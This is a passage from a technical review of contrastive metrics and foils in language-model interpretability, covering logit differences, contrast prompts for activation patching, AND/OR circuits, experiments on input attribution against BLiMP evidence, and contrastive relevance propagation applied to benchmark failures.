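log odds = log Σ exp(logit(w)) over valid answers − log Σ exp(logit(w)) over invalid answers

Z cancels here too, and each token's gradient is proportional to its share of its set's total probability. But these shares change with the logits, so the metric isn't linear, and DLA can split it into component scores only by holding the shares fixed.

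### What a contrast prompt changes

The contrast prompt should change only the information under study. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps the format and length of each prompt the same, so that any change in the output comes from the altered information. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) keeps the number of tokens the same so that positions correspond, because patching replaces an activation with the one at the same position in the other prompt.

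Several minimal changes are usually possible, and each tests something different. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "The Louvre is in" to find components that process the landmark, and an Italian translation to find those that represent the language. For an IOI prompt whose names appear in the order John, Mary, John, they list changes such as these:

| Names in the contrast prompt, in order | What patching can trace |
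|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Alice | What depends on a repeated name |

The choice of which tokens to change affects which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they detected one of the three main name mover heads, whether they used probability or the logit difference. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every combination of method and metric detected all three. They suggest trying changes to different tokens.

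*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that, in a protein model that detects repeated sequences, different ways of making contrast inputs led to circuits of different sizes but with a shared core. For approximate repeats, substitutions based on BLOSUM, a standard table of amino-acid similarities, gave the smallest circuits, and the larger circuits contained most of the components in these smaller ones.

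A contrast prompt should also avoid activations that ordinary text never produces. Adding random noise to a name's embedding can cause such activations, though it removes the need to find a replacement name. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers studied by Zhang and Nanda gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, whereas noise left 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that steer attention away from "John" recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise.

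Even a well-matched pair tests only one way of phrasing the task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found two groups of sentence templates, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups.

Unrelated prompts, such as those in Kramár and colleagues' random-text test, control for much less.

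### Swapping the names to cancel a bias

A model may prefer "John" to "Mary" regardless of the sentence, if only because "John" is more common. Nanda found that the learned bias in GPT-2's final normalisation alone favours "John" by about 1 logit, a third of the size of the total logit difference of about 3. Write s for the preference for the correct name and b for a fixed preference for "John". Then

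correct name minus other name, when the answer is "Mary" = s − b

correct name minus other name, when the answer is "John" = s + b

The average is s, so including each prompt with the names' roles reversed cancels the bias. The same applies to a single head. If a head adds 1.0 to the correct name and always adds 0.4 to "John", DLA gives the head 0.6 when the answer is "Mary", 1.4 when the answer is "John", and 1.0 on average.

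The model's total output can hide such biases. On the "shops" prompts, the correct name leads by 3.34 when it is "Mary" and by 3.20 when it is "John", so there is almost no net preference for "John". Other contributions must roughly offset the normalisation bias on these prompts.

AtP already assigns zero to a contribution that is identical on both prompts. Averaging over swapped pairs still helps, because a single pair can also reflect other peculiarities of the two names.

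### How erasing information can look like restoring it

When the clean and contrast prompts are mirror images, the logit difference goes from about −x to about x. Nanda points out the drawback that setting all the logits to zero restores half of this range without adding any information about the answer.

On the "shops" prompts, complete restoration would raise the logit difference from −3.20 to 3.34, a change of 6.54. A patch that erased all the model's information about the names would move the difference to about 0, which counts as 49% restoration (3.20 / 6.54). A component that restores 30% may therefore carry part of the correct answer or may only disrupt the wrong one. Restoring 80% requires more than erasure, because it brings the difference to 2.03, in favor of "Mary".

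Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two tokens' logits separately. If the patch carries information about "Mary", Mary's logit should rise, whereas a patch that disrupts the computation may only lower John's. Log probabilities are less conclusive because lowering a dominant token's logit raises the log probability of all the others. Comparing "Mary" with a third name such as "Susan" can help, because if the patch raises both equally, there is no evidence that it carries the correct answer.

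Changing the contrast prompt can avoid the problem. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Charlie gave the bag to", neither John nor Mary is the subject of the last clause, so the logit difference between them should start near zero, and erasing information then restores almost nothing.

### AND and OR circuits

Patching in the two directions can disagree even with a perfect pair of prompts. A breaking patch puts a contrast activation into the clean run, and a restoring patch puts a clean activation into the contrast run. Let components A and B each have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and let the metric combine them in one of three ways:

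AND = A × B

OR = A + B − A × B

SUM = (A + B) / 2

All three give 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, but patching A alone gives different results:

| Circuit | Breaking patch | Restoring patch |
|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| SUM | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Breaking patches therefore miss both parts of an OR circuit, and restoring patches miss both parts of an AND circuit. AtP gives exactly the same numbers as patching. The derivative with respect to A is B for the AND circuit and 1 − B for the OR circuit, so a more accurate gradient method would not remove the zeros in the table.

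Restoring patches can also miss earlier components in a chain. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. With random words as the contrast prompt, breaking patches find both the head and the neuron. Restoring patches find only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects both words. If the contrast prompt changed only "Nobel", a restoring patch would find the head too, because "Peace" would still be in place.

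In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this disagreement to classify edges. They label an edge AND if only breaking patches find it, OR if only restoring patches find it, and ADDER if both do. For edge attribution patching (EAP), this means computing gradients on both prompts. They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, using EAP and two slower methods.

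Removing edges gave results that matched the labels. Removing two AND edges into the same component did about as much damage as removing one, while removing a single OR edge did little. In the IOI circuit, OR edges into a component nearly always came from heads with the same function, which fits with those heads being backups for each other. At equal circuit sizes, removing circuits found by combining both directions hurt the model more than removing circuits found with breaking patches alone. The gain was largest for EAP. Faithfulness stayed about the same, as expected if a circuit needs only one of several interchangeable parts to work.

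The labels depend on where the cut-off falls. If one direction selects more edges than the other, some ADDER edges appear in only one list and get the wrong label, so Chen, Yang and colleagues selected equal numbers. Approximation errors in gradient methods can also leave an edge in only one list. For example, a saturated attention weight can hide an edge from the gradient on the clean prompt, so the edge appears only in the restoring list and looks like a backup. A few exact patches in both directions would show which explanation is right.

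### Checking the metric when there is no single answer token

Many behaviours can't be reduced to a choice between two words. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extends attribution patching to answers of several tokens, but contrasting two such answers removes the softmax normaliser Z only partly. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Z cancels up to and including the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the preceding tokens are different, so each answer has its own Z.

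Another approach is to turn the behaviour into a choice between labelled options. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) did this for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. It used 100 estimation questions, each with nine numerical answers labelled with letters. In one question, the true answer was 27 days, the low anchor was 15 and the high anchor was 49. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. The control prompt replaced the number in that sentence with a string of Xs, chosen to match its length in tokens.

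Their metric was the logit of the correct answer's letter minus the logit of the anchor's letter. Before using it for attribution, they checked whether it tracked the behaviour. For each question, they measured how far the anchor shifted the model's probability-weighted average of the nine answers, then correlated this shift with the fall in the metric.

| Model | Fall in metric, low / high anchor | Correlation with shift in estimate, low / high anchor |
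|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.28 / 2.29 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.69 / 7.10 | 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.78 / 1.41 | 0.34 / 0.18 |

The metric fell in every case, so anchors made their own answer more competitive with the correct one. But its correlation with the size of the behavioural effect was strong in some cases and weak in others. A circuit's faithfulness to the metric doesn't make up for a weak correlation. For high anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, circuits from EAP with integrated gradients scored 0.953 out of 1 for faithfulness, but the metric's correlation with the behaviour was only 0.18.

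Using only two answer options would give an obvious target and foil, but it distorted the behaviour in some models. With two options, both anchors moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's estimate in the expected direction on only 2% of questions, compared with 66% with nine. High anchors lowered its average estimate by 42% of the range between the smallest and largest answers. Llama-3.1-8B was hardly affected, at 87% with two options and 85% with nine.

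Owusu and colleagues also put each question's answers in four different orders, which reduces the influence of any preference for a particular letter, much as swapping names reduces the influence of a preference for "John". They caution that other metrics, such as the shift in the average estimate, may highlight different parts of the model. Their circuits apply only to the choice of a letter. A model that writes out its own estimate may respond to the anchor through intermediate steps that the multiple-choice format leaves out.

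## Controlled experiments on contrast

Subtracting a foil removes the evidence that two outputs share, but the remaining scores aren't necessarily more informative. Yin and Neubig (2022) ran an early controlled test in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They scored input tokens, not components, so their results apply to heads and neurons only by analogy.

One of their examples is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually give the most credit to the last token, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Contrasting "barking" with the foil "crying" makes "dog" important, while using "walking" as the foil makes "stop" important.

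### Three scores for input tokens

Write q(T) and q(F) for the model's outputs for the target and the foil, such as their logits, and x(i) for the embedding of input token i. The contrastive gradient is

g(i) = gradient of [ q(T) − q(F) ] with respect to x(i)

and the three scores are

gradient norm = sum of the absolute values of the entries of g(i)

gradient × input = g(i) · x(i)

erasure = [ q(T) − q(F) ] − [ q(T) − q(F) when x(i) is set to zero ]

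The ordinary versions leave out q(F). Two of the scores are closely related to the component methods. Erasure is activation patching that replaces an embedding with zeros, and gradient × input is the AtP estimate of that patch's effect, with the sign reversed. For both, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's.

This doesn't hold for the gradient norm. If the target's gradient is (3, 0) and the foil's is (−3, 0), each has a norm of 3, but the gradient of the difference has a norm of 6. The norm is also never negative, so it can't show whether a token favours the target or the foil.

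### Agreement with grammatical evidence

To evaluate the scores, Yin and Neubig needed sentences in which one earlier token determines the choice of the next word. They took them from BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. Yin and Neubig report results for 11 sets, covering five grammatical phenomena, and wrote a rule for each phenomenon to identify the deciding token.

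| Phenomenon | Example, with target / foil | Token that the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Katherine can't help herself / himself | The noun the pronoun refers to |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | The main verb |
| Determiner and noun | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | The determiner |
| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | "Even" |
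| Subject and verb | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | The subject |

They used three measures of agreement: the total score on the selected tokens, the number of tokens checked before reaching a selected one, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). MRR is the average, across sentences, of 1 divided by the rank of the first selected token. If that token ranks first, second and fourth in three sentences, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58.

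The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion. The results below are the published MRR values averaged over the 11 sets.

| Score | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
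| Random scores | 0.57 | | 0.57 | |

The foil raised the average in all six comparisons, but mostly by small amounts. Without it, the scores were little better than random. Results on many individual sets were worse with the foil. For gradient × input on GPT-Neo, the foil lowered agreement on eight of the 11 sets, and the average rose only because of large gains on two of the other three.

### Near and distant evidence

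Yin and Neubig found that contrast usually helped more when the deciding token was further from the predicted word. The pattern is clearest on GPT-2. The deciding token comes on average about one token before the predicted word in four of the sets, and two to four tokens before it in the other seven.

| Score on GPT-2 | Near evidence, no foil | Near evidence, foil | Distant evidence, no foil | Distant evidence, foil |
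|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Gradient × input | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Erasure | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.62 | | 0.53 | |

Ordinary gradient × input does very well when the evidence is near and worse than random when it is distant, as expected of a score that favours the last token in every sentence. In "Phillip was lifting this", the last token is the evidence, so the bias gives the right answer. Contrasting with a foil removes the part of the last token's influence that the target and foil share, which makes attributions worse in cases like this one and better in the rest. The result therefore shows that contrast corrects a bias towards the last token. It is weaker evidence that contrast helps to trace long-range influences, since "distant" here means at most about four tokens.

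The pattern is also less consistent on GPT-Neo. For erasure, the foil raised MRR by 0.20 on average when the evidence was near and by 0.07 when it was distant.

### Predicting the model's choice

A second experiment tested whether the scores help people predict what GPT-2 will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning each saw 400 sentences and said which of two words, such as "herself" or "himself", GPT-2 rated more likely in each. Some sentences had coloured highlights based on one of the scores, and others had no explanation. Yin and Neubig chose examples that GPT-2 got right half the time, so that the students couldn't succeed just by picking the correct word.

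| Explanation | Correct predictions | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient × input, no foil | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a small effect on the edge of conventional significance (p = 0.050 after adjusting for differences between students and between word pairs). The ratings changed much more for erasure, where the foil raised the share of explanations that students found useful by 18 points, so perceived usefulness is a poor guide to how much an explanation helps. When GPT-2 was wrong, none of the explanations helped much, and accuracy stayed between 47% and 52%, about chance.

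The task also suits contrastive scores, because the students had to choose between the same two words that the scores compared. Students asked to predict the next word without options might benefit less from them.

### Grouping foils by shared evidence

Yin and Neubig then asked which foils a model distinguishes from the target using the same evidence. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils. For each target, they computed contrastive scores on 500 Wikipedia sentences, joined each foil's scores into one vector, and used k-means to group foils with similar vectors.

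Some groups match grammatical categories closely. With "he" as the target, one group contains "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". The nearest neighbors of "she" in embedding space are more mixed and include "he", "they" and "we". With "page" as the target, one group consists of plural nouns. Other groups are less revealing. The group shown for the adverb "back" contains common words such as "the", "to" and "and".

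These are selected examples, with no score for how well the groups match grammar overall. They still suggest that a researcher choosing foils will learn more from one in each of several groups than from several in the same group, because foils in the same group should give similar scores.

### Decomposing the logit difference by input token

Later work used the same sentences to compare attribution methods. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) started with the direct contributions of attention to the logit difference, split by the position each head read from. They added these up over all layers to give each position a score, which they call Logit.

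By the middle layers, the residual stream at a position holds information from many earlier tokens, so ALTI-Logit estimates what proportion of each intermediate vector comes from each input token and divides the vector's logit contribution in those proportions. If two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, "upon" receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

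Ferrando and colleagues tested GPT-2 in three sizes, OPT with 125 million parameters, and two BLOOM models with up to 1.1 billion parameters. They dropped two of the 11 BLiMP sets because many sentences begin with phrases such as "Many people", where either word can signal a plural verb. They also dropped the total-score measure, which favours the gradient norm because that method's scores are always positive. To the remaining nine sets they added IOI and longer agreement sentences that contain misleading nouns. The table gives average MRR for GPT-2 small, with a foil in every case.

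| Method | BLiMP | Longer agreement sentences | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Logit | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Gradient × input | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

ALTI-Logit came first on subject-verb agreement in every model, but the gradient norm did much better than it on the argument-structure and negative-polarity sets in GPT-2 small. On BLiMP in GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit, which traces credit back to the inputs, scored 0.70, no better than Logit's 0.72.

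Every method used a foil, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of contrast. It does suggest that the choice of method can matter more than adding a foil. The methods differ by up to 0.26 on BLiMP, whereas adding a foil raised Yin and Neubig's averages by 0.01 to 0.12. On IOI, gradient × input did worse than random scores even with a foil.

### Metrics and contrast prompts in activation patching

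For components, the closest equivalent is Zhang and Nanda's comparison of the target's probability with the logit difference between the target and a foil. They tested both metrics with replaced names and with noise. These are the heads that passed their detection threshold on IOI in GPT-2 small when only the second "John" changed.

| Contrast prompt | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that oppose |
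|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced name | Logit difference | 5 | 2 |
| Replaced name | Probability | 5 | 1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 6 | 2 |
| Noise | Probability | 4 | 3 |

When a name in the prompt was replaced, both metrics found the same five helpful heads and disagreed only about one opposing head. The choice of metric may have made so little difference because a matched prompt already holds constant much of what a foil would cancel.

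The choice of metric mattered more with noise. Probability missed the name mover head that the logit difference detected. It also made L0H10 look like an opposing head, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name. On clean prompts, L0H10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but the noise largely destroyed this pattern.

Similar disagreements appeared on two other tasks. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the logit difference detected seven combinations of head and position after token replacement, while probability detected only two of them. On the task of predicting a later year, using the logit difference, replacement and noise each identified five helpful heads, but only three were the same. Noise also marked three heads as harmful, while replacement marked none.

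The largest disagreement was over where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. An earlier study had added noise to the subject of a sentence and located recall in the MLP blocks of the early-middle layers, at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. When they added noise, the effect of restoring the blocks again peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, there was no clear peak on any metric they used. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. When they added noise and measured probability, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

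The choice of metric changed how important the subject's last token seemed relative to its middle tokens. With replaced subjects, the total effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by the logit difference.

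Noise does not always produce the sharper peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacing numbers produced effects up to four times more concentrated than adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

These experiments show that the results depend on the metric, but they are less conclusive about which metric is right. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference to identify the IOI circuit, so judging metrics by their agreement with that circuit somewhat favours the logit difference.

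Recent benchmarks have a similar limitation. MIB grades circuits by the logit difference. Arora and colleagues added a second measure, compactness, which records how often the target's logit exceeds the foil's and gives small circuits more weight. They also used the logit difference as the metric for the gradient methods they compared. A ranking that correctly explained the target's probability could score poorly on both measures.

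### Text classification

The clearest null result comes from *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, in which Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 text classifiers in three sizes each. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient × input and the gradient norm to compare explanations of why a model predicted a class with explanations of why it predicted that class rather than a specific alternative, the foil.

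The contrastive and ordinary relevance scores were almost identical for positive and negative sentiment, with a correlation above 0.99. They still agreed closely in most models with either five medical occupations or eight animal classes.

Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that explain why someone is, for example, a nurse, or a nurse rather than a physician. When given the alternative occupation (the foil), people marked four words on average instead of eight. But the model's contrastive scores matched these words no better than its ordinary scores did. People's overall agreement with models mostly differed by no more than 0.06 between the two settings.

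*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), another study of classifiers, used some of the same kind of data but was more favourable, concluding that contrast gives a finer-grained understanding of a model's decisions. Its method explains why a model classifies someone as a dentist rather than an accountant, or as a dentist rather than a surgeon, and the relevant evidence changes with the foil. The two studies' conclusions are compatible because explanations can differ usefully for closely related classes and still be similar on average.

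### Whether the size of the output space matters

Yin and Neubig argue that contrast is especially useful for language models because these models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a classifier chooses among only a few labels. If so, contrastive and ordinary explanations should agree less as the number of possible outputs grows. Eberle and colleagues' correlations, averaged here over the three sizes of each model, allow a rough test of this prediction.

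| Model | Possible outputs | Five occupations | Eight animal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | The classes | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | The classes | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| T5 | Any token in the vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.67 |

T5 fits the prediction, because it writes the label as text and so has by far the most possible outputs, and its two kinds of explanation differ the most. The other comparisons don't fit, since going from five classes to eight never lowered the agreement, and RoBERTa and GPT-2 differ even though they choose among the same classes. The animal descriptions may also be easier to classify, and T5 differs from the others in architecture and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of output size.

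The two-class case suggests a better explanation. As with AtP, the target's log probability and the logit difference give essentially the same ranking when only two outputs are likely, however large the vocabulary. The number of plausible alternatives and the amount of evidence they share with the target should therefore matter, rather than the vocabulary's size. Consistent with this, Eberle and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation were more similar when the model was more certain of its answer, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.73 for RoBERTa.

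Contrast also helped in *Under the Influence* (2026), which uses influence functions to look for the training examples relevant to a sentence pair. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. For reflexive pronouns and negative polarity, subtracting the ungrammatical sentence's scores from the grammatical one's identified relevant examples much more precisely than using either set of scores alone. The ungrammatical sentence was less useful than the grammatical one, because "himself" is only one of several wrong forms that could replace "herself".

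A cleaner test would keep the model and the sentence fixed, compute the target's log probability over its k most likely alternatives, and vary k.

### What the ordinary score already contrasts

The apparent benefit of a foil also depends on the baseline. Subtracting a foil's logit removes the offset that dominates GPT-2's raw logits, but so does subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, as Chen and colleagues do. An experiment that compares only a raw logit with a logit difference can't separate the benefit of removing the offset from the benefit of choosing a good foil.

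Rankings can change considerably even without a foil. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used integrated gradients to score prompt tokens on 120 questions by their contribution to the same output token's logit, log probability and probability. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability.

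The last figure is the most surprising, because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the two metrics rank the inputs identically at any single point. They differ here because integrated gradients averages over a path from an empty input to the real one, and the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the model already assigns the token a high probability. If the ranking changes after adding a foil, attributing the change to the contrast therefore requires a comparison like this one.

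### What agreement with human-chosen evidence can show

Eberle and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which agree with the evidence people select, from faithful ones, which identify the tokens the model relied on most. BLiMP agreement measures plausibility directly, but faithfulness can only be inferred from it. If a model reliably writes "herself" after "Katherine can't help", "Katherine" is the only likely source of the gender, so a method that never highlights that word is probably missing something the model relied on.

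The inference from a method's score to its faithfulness to the model is weaker. A method that always highlighted the subject of a sentence would score well on subject-verb agreement for any model, even one that had learned no grammar. In "Many people have", a method that correctly shows a model relying on "Many" scores lower because "people" is the correct answer under the rule.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a score is wrong about the model either. Erasure measures exactly what happens when an embedding is set to zero, yet without a foil it agreed with the rules barely more than random scores did on GPT-2. The rules select whatever distinguishes the grammatical word from the ungrammatical one, so they favour contrastive scores. If a score correctly credits "help" with making some pronoun likely, that doesn't raise its agreement with the rules.

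Ferrando and colleagues tried to link the evidence to the model's behaviour. In GPT-2 XL, the deciding tokens contributed less to the logit difference when the model preferred the ungrammatical word. Some of this follows from arithmetic, because the contributions are parts of the logit difference, which is negative whenever the model makes that mistake.

Removing tokens and running the model again gives more direct evidence. When Nguyen deleted prompt and answer tokens in order of their scores, the ranking beat random orders on 91% of the output tokens tested. The test has to measure the quantity that the scores explain. For a contrastive score, deleting the top tokens should reduce the target's lead over the foil, but the target's probability may hardly change. Deletion needs no grammatical rule, so it can also be used on the mistakes on realistic benchmarks that *Contrastive Attribution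 in the Wild* examines, where no one knows in advance which token should have decided the answer.

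## Contrast applied to mistakes on realistic tasks

Grammar tests and IOI come with a ready-made target and foil. When a model fails a realistic task, the researcher has to find the token where it went wrong and a better token to compare it with. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on four standard benchmarks. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied one kind of mistake, a wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation, then tried to change the sign by editing the layers they had located.

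### Finding the wrong token and a correct alternative

Tan and colleagues collected failures from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, GAIA2 sets tasks for agents in simulated apps, MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus tests programming. For each failure, they chose the pair of tokens as follows:

1. Four language models each propose the first token at which the answer departs from a correct path. If at least two agree, a person checks the choice.
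2. Among the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that position, take the highest-ranked one that restores a correct continuation when it replaces the wrong token. If none does, try the ten most likely tokens of a larger Qwen3 model, and after that choose by hand.
3. Keep the pair only if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 higher than the alternative's.

A gap of 1 makes the wrong token about 2.7 times as probable as the alternative. It also leaves a margin for rounding, since a change in numerical precision can shift the gap by about 0.5.

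| Benchmark | Failures | Average input (tokens) | No clear first error | No valid alternative | Clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 54 | 0% | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 12,374 | 5% | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 116 | 6.7% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 169 | 43.3% | 36.8% | 19.6% |

Some failures were excluded for other reasons, such as text that never ended or a gap that was too small. The percentages are approximate because the published exclusions for IFEval would leave 13.5% of failures, not 20.8%.

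The procedure favours near misses. It excludes failures on tasks the model can't do at all, because changing one token won't fix them. It also excludes failures that build up gradually over many steps. The results below therefore describe mistakes where changing one token would have let the model continue correctly.

The models located the first error fairly reliably. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens no more than three places apart in 87% to 89%.

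The alternative may not need to restore a correct answer for the attribution to work. Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible alternatives for each of 12 randomly chosen failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. Relaxing the requirement might therefore let the method cover many more failures, although 12 cases is a small sample. The test also doesn't show how much the alternative contributes, because it includes no scores for the wrong token alone.

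### Passing the logit difference back through the network

To explain each choice, Tan and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP, to the logit difference. They used it to score the input tokens and every hidden state, which here means the whole residual stream at one layer and position. In a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

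relevance of input i = Σ over outputs j of [ x(i) W(i, j) / Σ x(k) W(k, j) ] × relevance of output j

The inner sum runs over all inputs k. If an output has a relevance of 2.0 and two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to it, those inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5.

Attention multiplies computed quantities together, and variants of the method treat these products differently. AttnLRP, which Tan and colleagues chose, splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, while CP-LRP gives all of it to the values.

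Halving makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Setting any one of them to zero changes the result by 24 in either case. The paper also reports that, on text classifiers based on BERT, CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the measured effects of removing inputs one at a time.

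As with RelP, one modified backward pass is enough to score every hidden state. The scores are what RelP would give with zeros as the inserted activations, apart from the sign and the treatment of attention. The method therefore needs no contrast prompt, which would be hard to write for a 12,000-token agent task. But without one, contributions that are the same on every input don't cancel. The start-of-text marker and other special tokens often receive very large scores, so Tan and colleagues leave these tokens out when rescaling the scores.

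The scores show which states matter but not how relevance passes between them. To obtain those connections, Tan and colleagues build a graph:

1. Run the backward pass from the logit difference and store the gradient at every hidden state.
2. Take one state in a later layer and compute its dot product with its stored gradient.
3. Run a backward pass from that number to an earlier layer. Multiply each earlier state by the resulting gradient and sum the entries, which gives the strength of its connection to the later state.
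4. Repeat for every position in the later layer.

With 252 tokens, the last step would need 252 backward passes for each pair of layers. Making 16 copies of the earlier layer's states and tracing a different later position in each copy reduces this to 16 passes. On an A100 GPU with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds but raised memory use from 14 to 215 MB.

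The benefit shrinks on long inputs. With 1,508 tokens, eight copies reduced the time from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds, but 16 copies took 3.45 seconds. An average GAIA2 input is eight times longer than 1,508 tokens.

For readability, the graphs keep only the strongest connections between each pair of layers, enough to cover 85% of the total absolute relevance. They can show that information from a certain word reaches the final position at layer 16, but not which head moved it, because Tan and colleagues scored only whole hidden states.

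### Which failures the scores explained

Two of the researchers judged by eye whether the input scores showed why the model preferred the wrong token, and turned to the graph when the scores did not. For IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, they found that the input scores alone explained most failures. For MATH, a substantial share of failures remained unexplained even with the graph.

In one IFEval failure, the instructions forbade commas, but the smallest model wrote one after "In the land of thy golden halls". When the comma is contrasted with "and", the word "commas" in the instructions should count against the comma, and it did in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one. Tan and colleagues call this underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The opposite pattern is overweighting an irrelevant token. In one programming task, for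 example, a model wrote "range(a" instead of "range(min", and the characters "(a" earlier in the prompt received a high score.

Explaining another mistake required the graph. The prompt instructed the model to repeat the request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model began again with "First" instead of opening a bracket. The input scores showed evidence for both tokens. In the graph, the evidence for the bracket rose sharply at layer 16 and briefly exceeded the evidence for "First", but fell behind it in later layers. The graph shows how "First" came out ahead, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't detect that it had already repeated the request.

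The researchers assigned a pattern only to failures they considered explained. In the first round of labelling, they did so for 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases and 5 of 16 MATH cases. If these cases are typical of all the clean pairs, the method explained roughly 18%, 12% and 13% of all failures on the three benchmarks.

In a typical unexplained MATH failure, the model had to estimate 1.0175 to the power 20, which is about 1.415. It correctly wrote "1.4", but then wrote "0" as the next digit instead of "1". Every number in the expression is relevant, and the model evidently used them, since it got the first two digits right. The error lies in how it estimated the power. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors may require following individual neurons.

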